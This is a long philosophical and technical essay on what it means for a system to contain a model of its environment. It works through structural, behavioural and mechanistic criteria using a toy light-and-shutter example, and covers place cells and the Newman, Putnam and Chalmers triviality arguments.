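# What it means for a physical system to contain a model of its environment

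## The question, its vocabulary and four test devices

People often say that one physical system contains a model of another. Neuroscientists say this about the rat's brain, where certain cells become active when the rat is in particular places. Control engineers say it about controllers, and AI researchers say it about neural networks that have learned to play a board game or continue a text. They usually make the claim to support a further conclusion, such as that the system will keep working when conditions change. But they test the claim in different ways, and a system that passes one test can fail another.

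The differences are large enough that some claims seem to contradict each other directly. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts that the roboticist Rodney Brooks gave up on internal models altogether in the late 1980s because, in his view, "the world is its own best model". Selection theorems, however, are proofs that any system that succeeds at a certain class of tasks must contain a model. Both sides could be right if they mean different things by "contain".

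### A small-scale model in the head

The modern form of the idea comes from *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), by the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik. Craik starts from the power of thought to predict events. For example, an engineer can predict whether a bridge will hold a train before anyone builds it. He translates the bridge into words or numbers, reasons from these to other words or numbers, and translates the result back into a prediction about the bridge.

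Some machines go through the same three steps. Kelvin's tide predictor consists of pulleys on levers and looks nothing like the sea, but it adds oscillations of various frequencies, and their sum closely follows the height of the tide at a given place. This is enough to make it a model for Craik, who defines a model as any physical or chemical system that "has a similar relation-structure to that of the process it imitates". He hypothesizes that nervous systems work the same way. An organism that carries in its head a "small-scale model" of the outside world and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives, choose the best, and react to situations before they arise.

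Craik's proposal combines at least three conditions: the model works like the thing it models, it is inside the organism, and the organism uses it ahead of events. His own examples show that some of these conditions can hold without the others. Engineers use a toy boat in a tank to design an ocean liner, but the boat is outside their heads. The emptying of a pool and the discharge of an electrified cat's fur run parallel to each other, he observes, though nobody uses either to predict the other. A model also has to work in the same way only "in the aspects under consideration at any moment", which someone has to choose, and any working model breaks down somewhere. A person who says that a brain contains a model could therefore be asserting the likeness, the location, the use, or all three.

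The phrase "world model" has since acquired further meanings. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous". Researchers apply the phrase to models that predict dynamics, video generators, learned simulators, and networks that predict observations and actions together. Even a policy (the function that maps an agent's observations and given goal to its next action) may count as containing an implicit world model. According to the survey *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), the chip maker NVIDIA uses the term for systems that learn an environment's dynamics and generate videos of it. Danijar Hafner and his co-workers use it for systems that use a compressed internal code to predict what an action will lead to, and need not produce a picture.

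The choice of meaning changes what counts as a good result. A vision researcher may judge a world model by how faithful its frames look, while a specialist in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and reward, asks whether it improves performance on the task. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) warns that two papers can therefore both report strong progress with no way to compare them. Another survey, *World Models* (2026), proposes separating predictive world models, which forecast future states given an action and so help with decisions, from generative world simulators, which produce realistic sensory data but may offer no control. *WorldFoundry* (2026), one of the newest attempts at a definition, still lists the lack of a precise, shared one as a fundamental obstacle.

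Much of this vocabulary concerns things that engineers build and label as world models. As Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, we know where the model is in these systems and how it got there, because the designers decided both. The hard cases are brains, and networks trained for some other purpose, where somebody claims to have found a model that nobody installed. The label doesn't help with these cases, because under the definition that Li and colleagues propose, a network can be called a "world model" without containing one.

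### System, environment, state

The *system* is the part of the world that supposedly contains the model, and the *environment* is the part being modeled. The line between them is a choice, and sometimes an awkward one. The *state* of either is everything about its present condition that affects what it does next. Its *dynamics* are the rule by which one state follows another. The system's *inputs* are what reaches it from the environment, such as sensor readings, and its *outputs* are what it does in return.

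Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, formalize this in discrete time steps. Their system has a set of states *X*, a readout function *r*: *X* → *A* that gives its action in each state, and an update function *u*: *X* × *S* → *X* that gives its next state from its present state and a sensor reading. Engineers call this a Moore machine. The action depends on the state alone, so a new reading cannot affect the action until the next step. In a Mealy machine, a single function takes the present state and input and returns the next state and output, so the system can respond to an input within the same step. Virgo and colleagues use the Moore form for the agent and the Mealy form for its environment, and they note that the choice could be reversed with small changes. The formalism describes any two things that affect each other and change over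 time, whether or not they compute anything in the ordinary sense.

We can now use these terms to state the criteria that people apply. Under the *structural criterion*, a system contains a model if its states and their relations mirror those of the environment. Under the *behavioural criterion*, it contains a model if its outputs are those that a model would produce. *Predictive use* requires the system to run some internal process ahead of its input, or without it, and act on the result. The *mechanistic criterion* requires something inside the system to carry information about the environment and drive the system's behaviour, and it is usually tested in two ways. *Decodability* means that a function of some permitted kind can compute the environment's state from the system's internal state. *Counterfactual role* means that if the internal state had been different, the behaviour would have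 differed as if the environment had been different. Finally, an observer can ask for an *interpretation map*, a function that assigns a belief about the environment to each internal state, such that the beliefs change as a reasoner's would.

Researchers disagree about these criteria. Li and colleagues argue that it would be easy to write a program that predicts every next board in tic-tac-toe with perfect accuracy from a stored table of move sequences, and they see no use in saying that such a program has a model of the game. Someone who holds the behavioural criterion must either say that the program has a model or find a behavioural test that it fails. Almost any system meets the internal criteria unless whoever applies them restricts what counts as a match between a system's internal states and its environment. Li and colleagues report that a definition that avoids this problem is surprisingly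 hard to write.

### Being a model and having one

The Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed, is the standard example for a further distinction. The engine spins a pair of metal balls around a central column. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and a linkage closes the throttle valve, which reduces the flow of steam and slows the engine. When the engine slows down, the reverse happens. Because the balls' distance from the column varies with the engine's speed, the neuroscientist Anil Seth calls the governor an implicit model in *The predictive brain and its cybernetic origins*. He adds that on some broad theories, even a fish's body is an implicit model of the water it swims in.

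Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, distinguish *being* a model from *having* one. An outside observer can treat the governor as being a model of its environment, but the governor does not have a model that it uses to infer anything. A brain that predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to correct its predictions is, in their view, better described as having one. They think this difference is a matter of degree and bears on whether a system can imagine things or consider what would have happened otherwise. They consider the hypothesis that a system has a model worth adopting if it leads to new, testable predictions. That seems a sensible rule for choosing hypotheses, but it leaves open what about the system makes the hypothesis true.

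Theories of how organisms persist run into the same ambiguity. The free energy principle holds, roughly, that anything that stays intact over time must embody a model of its environment. Critics have asked whether such models belong to the organisms or to the scientists who study them. *On Bayesian mechanics*, a defence of the principle, replies that in one sense "being a model" is shorthand for saying that the system instantiates the statistical relations in the theorist's equations. This is a much weaker claim than that every cell consults a picture of its surroundings.

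Virgo and colleagues connect *being* a model with a homomorphism from the environment to the system, which is a map from the environment's states to the system's states that preserves how states follow one another but may merge some of them. They connect *having* a model with internal states that encode beliefs about the environment. These labels are hard to apply even to their own account. They call it having a model because it concerns encoded beliefs, but they concede that "is a model" might suit it as well because an observer attributes those beliefs.

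In ordinary life a model also has a user. People learn from a map of the solar system only by reading it. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell asks what uses the model when it is inside a brain or a machine, and she regards this as still poorly understood. The question is a fair one for anyone who claims that a system has a model and doesn't merely resemble something.

### Where things are and how they change

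Mitchell describes a scale, proposed by the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, that ranks models by the questions they can help to answer. A lookup table, which stores answers to a fixed list of questions, ranks lowest. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun, but not where Mercury will be at noon tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can show that. A gravitational simulator can also show how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier.

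The map is a *state model*, which represents how things stand now, and the orrery is a *transition model*, which represents how one state leads to the next. Published definitions differ on which of these a world model must be. Li and colleagues require only a state model. They give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose network represents the robot's place on a floor plan, and they leave the effects of actions to future work. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) defines a world model as a compressed model of the physical world's state transitions. A network that tracks the robot's place perfectly but contains nothing about where the robot will go next meets Li and colleagues' definition but not the 2026 paper's.

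Zhu explains that control theory has long treated these as separate problems. In filtering, the engineer knows the dynamics and estimates the current state from incomplete observations. In system identification, the engineer estimates the dynamics themselves from data. But filtering still depends on the dynamics. A Kalman filter, the classical method for linear systems with Gaussian noise, repeatedly carries its last estimate forward using the known dynamics and then corrects the result with a new observation. A system that keeps track of something it cannot currently observe may therefore need to embody something about how that thing changes, whereas a wall thermometer does not.

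### A light, a shutter and four devices

A very small environment is enough to compare the criteria. A light moves through positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, then returns to 0. It moves one step at each tick of a clock, so if its position is *y*, its next position is *y* + 1 modulo 4. A shutter must be open exactly when the light is at 2. The shutter does not affect the light.

In computer science terms, the light is a deterministic finite automaton, meaning that it has finitely many states and the rule determines which comes next. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents tests for environments of this general kind, which also includes larger environments such as board games and street navigation.

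Four devices can work the shutter. At each tick the light takes up its position, the device's sensors respond, the device updates its internal state if it has one, and the shutter opens or closes. All this happens within one tick, as in a Mealy machine.

The COUNTER has a single sensor, at position 0, which gives a flash only when the light is there. It stores a number from 0 to 3. A flash sets the number to 0, and at each tick without a flash the device adds 1, modulo 4. It holds the shutter open when the number is 2.

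The REFLEX has a single sensor at position 2 and opens the shutter when that sensor fires. It has no memory, so formally it has only one state.

The IDLE COUNTER is a REFLEX with a complete COUNTER mechanism added, including the sensor at 0. The number cycles as it does in the COUNTER, but no wire connects it to the shutter, which the sensor at 2 still controls.

The BUFFER has a sensor at position 0 only, and stores its last three readings. At each tick it adds a new reading and drops the oldest. It opens the shutter when the readings, from oldest to newest, are "flash, none, none". Three readings with two possible values each allow eight combinations, but only four occur while the light keeps to its cycle.

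The table follows them through seven ticks, with the light already some way into its run.

| Tick | Light | Sensor at 0 | Sensor at 2 | Number in COUNTER and IDLE COUNTER | Readings in BUFFER, oldest first | Shutter under all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | flash | none | 0 | none, none, flash | closed |
| 1 | 1 | none | none | 1 | none, flash, none | closed |
| 2 | 2 | none | fires | 2 | flash, none, none | open |
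| 3 | 3 | none | none | 3 | none, none, none | closed |
| 4 | 0 | flash | none | 0 | none, none, flash | closed |
| 5 | 1 | none | none | 1 | none, flash, none | closed |
| 6 | 2 | none | fires | 2 | flash, none, none | open |

At tick 2 the COUNTER opens the shutter because its number has reached 2, and the BUFFER opens it because the flash has moved to the oldest place. The REFLEX and the IDLE COUNTER open it because the light has just struck the sensor at 2. One tick later the number is 3, the flash has dropped out of the BUFFER and the sensor at 2 detects no light, so all four close the shutter. At tick 4 the flash sets the number to 0, though adding one to 3 would also have given 0. The cycle then repeats.

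The match holds in *normal running*, meaning that the light never skips or stalls, every part works, and the light has passed position 0 at least once since the device started. The last condition matters only for the devices that rely on the flash. If the COUNTER starts with a stored 1 and the light's first position is 1, the stored number becomes 2 and the shutter opens one tick too early. The next flash corrects this, and from then on the COUNTER opens and closes the shutter at the same ticks as the other three devices.

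## Structural correspondence as a criterion

The four devices open and close the shutter at the same ticks, so telling them apart requires looking inside them. A device meets the structural criterion if its internal states stand in the same relations to one another as the light's positions do. On a map, for example, if one point lies closer to a second point than to a third, the same is true of the cities they stand for. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, defines a structural correspondence as a mapping from one set of things to another that preserves a relation in this way. For things that change over time, the relation of most interest is which state follows which.

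### Mapping and stepping

Let *X* be the set of a device's internal states and *f* its step function, so that a device in state *x* will be in state *f*(*x*) one tick later. Let *Y* be the set of the light's positions and *g* its step function, here *g*(*y*) = *y* + 1 modulo 4. A map *h* from *X* to *Y* assigns a position to each internal state. It is a homomorphism if, for every state *x*,

*h*(*f*(*x*)) = *g*(*h*(*x*)).

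On the left, the device takes a step and the map then translates its new state into a position. On the right, the map translates the old state first and the light then takes a step. Both must give the same position. If every position also corresponds to exactly one internal state, the map is invertible and is an isomorphism.

The functions *f* and *g* describe how each thing moves by itself, so we must remove a device's input before applying the definition to it. Suppose someone cuts the wire from the sensor at 0, so that every later reading is "none". The COUNTER now adds 1, modulo 4, at every tick. Let *h* send each stored number to the position with the same number, and start from a stored 3. If the COUNTER steps first, it reaches 0, which *h* sends to position 0. If we apply *h* first, we get position 3, from which the light moves to position 0. The same holds for the other three numbers,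 and no two numbers share a position, so *h* is an isomorphism.

We can map each set of readings in the BUFFER to the position at which it occurs in normal running. While the sensor works, the BUFFER passes through all four sets in step with the light, because a new flash arrives whenever the light returns to 0. The table shows what happens if someone cuts the wire in both devices just after tick 4.

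| Tick | Light | Number in COUNTER | Readings in BUFFER, oldest first | Shutter under COUNTER | Shutter under BUFFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | none, none, flash | closed | closed |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | none, flash, none | closed | closed |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | flash, none, none | open | open |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | none, none, none | closed | closed |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | none, none, none | closed | closed |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | none, none, none | closed | closed |
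| 10 | 2 | 2 | none, none, none | open | closed |

The disconnected BUFFER matches the light for three more ticks and then stays at "none, none, none", dropping one "none" and adding another at each tick, while the light moves on from 3 to 0. No map from the BUFFER's states to the light's positions is a homomorphism, because a state that follows itself would have to map to a position that follows itself, and the light has no such position. The BUFFER cycled only because it was receiving the light's cycle through the sensor, whereas the COUNTER cycles without input.

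A homomorphism can also map several states to one. A counter that runs from 0 to 7 can be mapped this way onto the light's four positions, with 0 and 4 both mapping to position 0, 1 and 5 to position 1, and so on. The counter has more states than it needs. Shea tolerates this redundancy, although it can make the match approximate under his stricter definition, which requires that the relation hold between two internal states if and only if it holds between the things they map to.

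The map may instead run from the environment to the system, as it does in Virgo and colleagues' account of what it is to *be* a model. Merging states then makes the system coarser than its environment. For example, a device that alternates between "even" and "odd" lumps position 0 with 2, and 1 with 3. Everything it registers about the light is correct, but it cannot work the shutter, which must open at 2 and stay closed at 0. At the extreme, the map can send all four positions to the single state of the REFLEX. This also preserves succession, since that state always follows itself, so the REFLEX meets the criterion without distinguishing any of the positions. Anyone who uses homomorphism as a criterion therefore has to say which way the map runs and which distinctions it must keep.

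### Why shared structure seems to matter

Swoyer (1991) argues in *Structural representation and surrogative reasoning* that shared structure matters because it lets us draw conclusions about a thing by reasoning about its representation. For example, someone who can see the COUNTER but not the light can infer from a reading of 2 that the light will be back at 0 in two ticks.

As with Kelvin's tide predictor, the model need not look like its target. This matters for brains, since nothing in the head turns red and round when a person sees a tomato. The philosophers Gerard O'Brien and Jonathan Opie base mental representation on *second-order resemblance*, in which relations among internal states match relations among objects, whatever the states are made of. Shea describes a possible example in which the firing rate of each neuron in a population is treated as one coordinate, so that every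 pattern of activity is a point in a space. The distances between a person's patterns predict which objects that person will judge to be alike. Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, thinks that structural representation is just analog representation, which would put these cases in the same category as the liquid thermometer.

In animal navigation, the correspondence can be stated in exact mathematical terms. An animal's position is the integral of its velocity over time. Gallistel (2017), in *Learning and Representation*, explains that the brain computes the same integral from velocity signals, adding each new displacement to the sum of earlier ones, a process sailors call dead reckoning. The addition in the brain parallels the animal's movement, and the animal uses the result to set a course for home. Gallistel calls this a *functioning homomorphism*, meaning that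 the representing system uses the parallel in dealing with what it represents. He points out that the stored sum must not shrink over time, because the brain would then represent a stationary animal as getting closer to its nest.

The word "functioning" adds a condition about use to the condition about structure. Most philosophers think some such addition is necessary because of two objections to using structure alone.

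### Resemblance runs both ways

Nelson Goodman objected that resemblance is symmetric but representation is not. A portrait may represent the Duke of Wellington, but the Duke does not represent the portrait, even though they resemble each other equally. Isomorphism is also symmetric, so if it makes the COUNTER a model of the light, it also makes the light a model of the COUNTER. Requiring only a homomorphism avoids the problem in some cases, because a homomorphism that merges states cannot be reversed, but it does not help with the COUNTER and the light.

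Bartels (2006), in *Defending the Structural Concept of Representation*, replies that homomorphism determines only what a thing could represent, and that a separate intentional or causal mechanism picks out its actual target. This seems right for the COUNTER. Its number controls a shutter whose function depends on where the light is, and nothing about the light depends on the number.

The structural view has more difficulty explaining how models can be wrong. *Varieties of misrepresentation and homomorphism*, a reply to Bartels, argues that homomorphism fails to account for misrepresentation. Two faulty COUNTERs illustrate the problem. One runs a tick ahead of the light but is still isomorphic to it under a map shifted by one, so we cannot tell from the structure alone that it is wrong. We call it wrong because the shutter opens when the stored value is 2, which fixes the map we should use.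 The other has worn parts and skips from 2 straight to 0. With its input cut, it has no homomorphism to the light, so under a strict definition it is not a model at all, though we want to call it a bad model. Shea's remedy is to allow an approximate correspondence, provided it is close enough to explain what the system achieves.

### A correspondence that nobody uses

The other objection is that correspondences are too easy to obtain. Shea imagines pairing each macaque in a dominance hierarchy with a different internal state, chosen arbitrarily. We can always define a relation on the states that copies the ranking, by calling one state "above" another whenever its macaque outranks the other's. In the same way, he remarks, the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London corresponded to the settlements, mountains and rivers of India before anyone surveyed the country. Max Newman and Hilary Putnam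 developed formal arguments from this kind of observation.

Some correspondences are more natural than this, but the system still does not use them. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, so we can put the calls in a matching order. But a monkey that hears the eagle call responds to that call without comparing it with the others. The IDLE COUNTER is a purer case because its number is isomorphic to the light by any standard that the COUNTER meets, but no wire connects it to the shutter.

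Ramsey (2007), in *Demands on a representational theory*, the opening chapter of *Representation Reconsidered*, gives a reason to care whether it is wrong to say that the IDLE COUNTER contains a model. He asks whether the notion of representation explains anything in a theory, and compares it to the celestial spheres. In Ptolemy's astronomy, the spheres explained what held the stars in formation as they circled the Earth. Once Copernicus proposed that the Earth turns instead, nothing was needed to hold the stars, but astronomers kept the spheres. Ramsey believes that much of cognitive science has kept "representation" in the same way, as a word for any inner state that has causes and effects. He observes that if every such state is a representation, a purely mechanical theory of the mind without representations becomes almost impossible to conceive, and the claim that minds use them is no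 longer interesting. Sprevak explains in a review of the book that Ramsey would redescribe most of these states as causal relays.

The REFLEX illustrates what he means. Its shutter opens because its sensor fires, and calling the sensor's signal a representation of the light adds nothing to that explanation. Mentioning the stored number in the IDLE COUNTER also adds nothing, but this is because the number plays no part in moving the shutter.

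### Exploiting a correspondence

Shea tries to meet this demand while keeping structure at the centre of his account. He calls a structural correspondence *exploitable* if it meets two conditions. First, later processing in the system must be systematically sensitive to the relation among the internal states. Second, the corresponding relation in the world, and the things it relates, must matter to the system's tasks. Tasks are outcomes that the system produces reliably and that evolution, learning, survival or design has reinforced. The system *exploits* the correspondence if the correspondence directly explains how the system performs those tasks.

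The first condition determines which relation to look at. Suppose the COUNTER stores its number as one of four voltages. An engineer could reassign the voltages so that 0 and 1 were no longer neighbours on the scale, and the COUNTER would behave the same as long as each voltage still led to the correct next one and the shutter opened at the correct voltage. The COUNTER therefore depends on which state follows which, not on how close the states are in voltage.

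Shea tests the account on a driverless car invented by the philosopher Robert Cummins. The car carries a card with a slit in it, and a pin in the slit steers the wheels. As the car rolls forward, cogs on the rear axle pull the card along, so that a bend in the slit reaches the pin just as the car reaches a bend in the track. The car has no sensors for the walls, so the pin must start in the right place and the bends on the card must be spaced to match those on the track. Shea adds that if the car constantly detected its location and set the pin accordingly, it would no longer be exploiting the correspondence, even if it carried the same card.

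In his 1990 book *The Organization of Learning*, Gallistel required a functioning *isomorphism* that was also rich, meaning that many operations in the representing system correspond to operations in what it represents. Shea does not require richness but is much stricter in another way. Gallistel accepted isomorphisms that exist only through an interpretive code. Shea objects that a lookup table would then qualify, since its reactions to its symbols are enough to define relations among them. He also excludes the honeybee's dance because, although different dances correspond systematically to different directions of nectar, a bee deciding where to fly uses a single dance and not the relations between dances.

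### Place cells and the choice of a route

The best-known biological candidate is the set of place cells in the rat's hippocampus, neurons that each fire when the animal is in a particular location. Shea reproduces John O'Keefe and Neil Burgess's plots of thirty-two such cells, recorded while a rat moved freely around a square arena. One cell fires in the top right-hand corner and another halfway down the left side. Together, the cells indicate the rat's location very accurately.

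Place cells that each fire when a rat is in a particular location are, by themselves, only an array of detectors. The rat could learn to press a lever in one corner by relying on the cell for that corner, without using any relation between cells. Cells for nearby locations also tend to activate one another, and this relation mirrors space, whereas the cells' physical arrangement in the brain does not. The rat may build these links as it explores, since cells for neighbouring places then fire one after the other.

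The links become visible when the rat is resting or asleep and its location no longer drives the cells. The cells then fire in sequences that correspond to paths through the arena. In *replay*, the sequence follows a route the rat has taken before. In *preplay*, it follows a route the rat is about to take, leading to a place where the rat has found rewards or seen someone put food.

Shea thinks the current evidence suggests that rats use this hippocampal activity to plan. For the sake of argument, he supposes that several sequences run towards the reward and the rat follows the shortest, though he expects the real search to go on in parallel across the whole array. The duration of a sequence would then stand in for distance on the ground, and the match between the two would explain how a rat finds efficient routes from many starting points. This would meet his conditions, but that conclusion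 depends heavily on the supposition. We would also expect to record a sequence before the matching run if another part of the brain had already chosen the route and the hippocampus was reflecting that choice.

Shea describes experiments on people by Quentin Huys and colleagues in which subjects moved among six boxes by making three to five left-or-right choices, each with its own gain or loss. They never saw the layout and had to learn it from the results. Their choices fitted a model in which they searched ahead through possible sequences but gave up on any branch that began with a large loss. From one box, for example, they ignored a path that began with a loss of 70 pence, although it would have left them 50 pence ahead overall. This is good evidence that they planned using a learned structure, but again it does not identify which brain states carry that structure. Shea presents the case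 as showing only how such a representation could work.

### Success that depends on the degree of similarity

*Structural representations* (Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, 2017) proposes that structural similarity must be a cause of success, meaning that changing the degree of similarity would change the degree of success. In the paper's thought experiment, an experimenter puts a rat in a maze it knows and distorts the co-activation links among its place cells by a measured amount. If the rat is exploiting the correspondence, it should get worse at finding food in proportion to the distortion.

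Defenders of the criterion argue that the brain's structure alone determines what the rat does, but that its success also depends on the maze. This answers a possible objection that the brain's structure is the cause and similarity adds nothing, since the experiment changes only the brain. Suppose we rewire the COUNTER to step through 0, 1, 3, 2. The shutter now opens when the light is at 3, one tick late. If we then make the light visit its positions in the order 0, 1, 3, 2, the COUNTER is right again, with no further change inside it. To predict success, we therefore need to know how well the two orders match.

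Gładziejewski and Miłkowski expect more similarity to help only within a range, because a very detailed map is hard to use and a statistical model that fits past data too closely predicts new data badly.

They use the condition to separate structural representations from detectors. A thermostat's metal strip bends further as the room gets warmer, so its shapes correspond to temperatures. But the thermostat would work just as well if the strip's shape at 33 °C were closer to its shape at 17 °C than to its shape at 34 °C, provided that each shape still switched the furnace correctly. The environment also controls what a detector does, whereas a structural representation can guide action by running on its own. Their clearest case is an imaginary system with no senses, which behaves correctly because its internal process keeps pace with the world. The COUNTER with its wire cut is such a system.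 They add that no real system could survive for long like this, because its errors would build up, and that they would expect internal simulation to work together with detectors that correct it. The intact COUNTER, with its flash once per cycle, has this mixed design.

Facchin, in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, rejects the distinction between receptors and structural representations. He argues that at least some receptors, which are standard examples of states that do not count as representations, satisfy even the most demanding account of what structural representations do. The BUFFER lends this some support. An engineer might describe it as a sensor with a two-tick delay. Yet for those two ticks it runs independently of the light, and the shutter opens on time only because the flash moves through the BUFFER at the rate at which the light moves from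 0 to 2. The more slowly the BUFFER shifted its readings, the later the shutter would open. To deny that the BUFFER models even that part of the cycle, one needs a condition beyond similarity and use.

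## Proofs that an unrestricted mapping makes anything a model

The pebbles on Horse Guards Parade match the geography of India only because we may pair them with towns and rivers in any way we like. Max Newman in 1928 and Hilary Putnam in 1988 worked out the consequences of this freedom. If nothing restricts the mapping, almost any object meets the structural criterion for being a model of almost any environment.

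### Any collection can have any structure

Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. We know the pattern of the relations between things there, but not what those relations are. The mathematician Max Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that if this were all we knew, we would know almost nothing about that world.

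Newman counts two systems as having the same structure if they are isomorphic, and the relations need not involve succession in time. His example is a group of people, some of whom know each other, and a sheet of paper with a dot for each person and a line between the dots of any two acquaintances. In this example we know what both relations are. On Russell's view, we can say only that *some* relation with the right pattern exists, and Newman points out that one always does, because any list of pairs defines a relation in Russell's own sense of the word.

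We can give a spoon, a brick, a coin and a shoe the structure of the four-position light by listing the pairs (spoon, brick), (brick, coin), (coin, shoe) and (shoe, spoon), and saying that the second member of each pair "follows" the first. The spoon then corresponds to position 0, the brick to position 1, and so on. This requires only that there be four objects. Newman likewise concludes that saying the world has a certain structure under some unspecified relation tells us only how many things it contains.

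Newman considers whether Russell could count only "real" relations and exclude "fictitious" ones, whose only property is that they hold between the listed pairs. He imagines four events named *a*, α, β and γ, and a structure in which the first is related to each of the others, with no other links. The relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" has exactly this pattern, and it is real, though trivial. Russell can't solve this by counting only "important" relations, because on his view we know nothing about these relations except which things they connect, so we have no basis for ranking their importance. Newman thinks Russell has to admit that we know at least one relation directly, such as two events being causally next to each other.

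For a device and a light, we know the relation that matters, which is the order in which states follow one another in time. We can't choose that order, so we lose Newman's freedom to invent relations, but we can still decide what counts as a state.

### A rock that keeps step with the light

Putnam used this second freedom in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality*. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996) describes the construction. Putnam assumes that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it. He divides the history of a rock from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute stages, which therefore have no total states in common. To map the rock to an automaton that alternates between states A and B, he defines the rock as being in A during the first, third, fifth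 and seventh stages and in B during the others. The rock then goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton does.

We can do the same for the light over seven ticks. Call the rock's successive states *r*0 to *r*6.

| Tick | Light | Rock | Label that follows the light | Label that follows a light running backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | *r*0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | *r*1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | *r*2 | 2 | 2 |
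| 3 | 3 | *r*3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | *r*4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | *r*5 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | *r*6 | 2 | 2 |

Let *h* be the map that gives the labels in the fourth column. The labels follow the same sequence as the light's positions, so *h* satisfies the homomorphism condition for all seven ticks. It merges *r*0 with *r*4, but merging states seemed harmless for the counter that ran from 0 to 7. The last column shows that the same rock, over the same ticks, also matches a light that runs in the opposite direction. With other labels, it would match seven moves of a chess program.

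John Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his 1990 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, made the same claim about the wall behind him. He said it was running Wordstar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules is isomorphic to the program. A big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs. Searle offers no construction as detailed as Putnam's. He grants that a tighter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall by requiring causal relations among program states. He thinks a deeper problem would remain, because physical states are symbols only if somebody assigns them that role.

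The conclusion matters because we want to use claims about internal structure to explain and predict things. Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, gives the example of a robot that is supposed to run a certain path-finding program. If it runs every path-finding program at once, we cannot predict its route through an obstacle course from the programs it runs, but once it has taken a route, we can always find a program it "was running" that would have chosen that route. He also observes that the argument requires only that the physical world have enough distinct states, whatever their character or arrangement.

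*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that if any physical system implements any computation under a suitable interpretation, and computation is enough for consciousness, then rocks, clouds and the economy can be conscious. The paper takes this as a reason to reject the idea that computation is enough.

### Transitions that did not happen

Chalmers replies that Putnam's rock matches one run of the automaton, not the automaton itself. If a cloud had covered the sun at tick 3, the rock might have gone into some state other than *r*4, so the step from "3" to "0" was accidental. An automaton may also have states that it never enters on a given run, and the rock has nothing that corresponds to them. Chalmers therefore requires that if the system *were* in a state with a given label, for whatever reason, it *would* move to a state with the correct next label. This must hold for every transition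 in the automaton's specification, including those that never occur.

He then shows that this stronger condition is easy to meet. Suppose the object contains a *clock*, any part that reliably goes through a series of distinct states whatever happens around it. If we label the clock's successive states 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1 and so on, clouds no longer matter. He adds a *dial*, a part that stays wherever someone sets it, to cover the states that a run never reaches. Imagine that the light has a second track with positions 4 and 5, and that it would alternate between them if someone moved it there. We label the clock's states 0, 1, 2, 3, 0 and so on when the dial is at its first mark, and 4, 5, 4, 5 and so on when it is at its second. If the dial had been at the second mark, the object would have gone through the states of the second track. Every required statement about what would happen is now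 true, provided that the clock never runs out of new states.

Chalmers concludes that an automaton without input has too little structure to describe a mind. Its states form sequences that end in loops, and a clock and a dial can reproduce any such arrangement. The light is such an automaton, so to claim only that a system's states can follow one another as the light's positions do is to claim very little, even with Chalmers's condition added.

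Input makes the mapping harder to construct, because one state can then lead to several others and a clock alone does the same thing whatever input it receives. A system can avoid this problem by recording every input it has ever had, so that no two histories lead to the same physical state. Chalmers compares a machine that outputs 0 for every number with one that tests whether each number is prime and then outputs 0 anyway. If we add a dial and a complete record of inputs to the simple machine, it satisfies the definition for the prime-testing one. In general, anything with the right input–output behaviour, a dial and an input record has the internal structure of any automaton with that behaviour. For models, this would make the structural criterion nearly equivalent to the behavioural one.

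Chalmers's solution is to consider automata whose states have parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and each must change correctly for every possible combination of the parts' states. To see why this is demanding, suppose the COUNTER stores its number in two switches, as 00, 01, 10 and 11. At each tick without a flash, the right switch flips, and the left switch flips only if the right one was at 1.

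Now let the two halves of a rock stand for the switches, and suppose that each half contains its own clock. Take a state of the left half labelled 0. The left half's next state must be labelled 0 if the right half's current state is labelled 0, and 1 if it is labelled 1. But the left half's clock runs independently of the right half, so its next state is the same in both cases, and no labelling can satisfy both requirements. The left half would have to respond to the right half, as the left switch does in the COUNTER, and an ordinary rock has no mechanism for that.

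A system could still qualify trivially if every part recorded the entire previous state of all the parts. A system with three parts would triple in size at every step and be about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> times larger after a hundred steps. No such object could exist, but Chalmers thinks a good definition should still exclude it, and he leaves open how. He is also unsure about requiring the parts to occupy separate regions, because computers with virtual memory move stored values around. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) report a newer triviality proof for neural networks that holds even with requirements on causation and parts.

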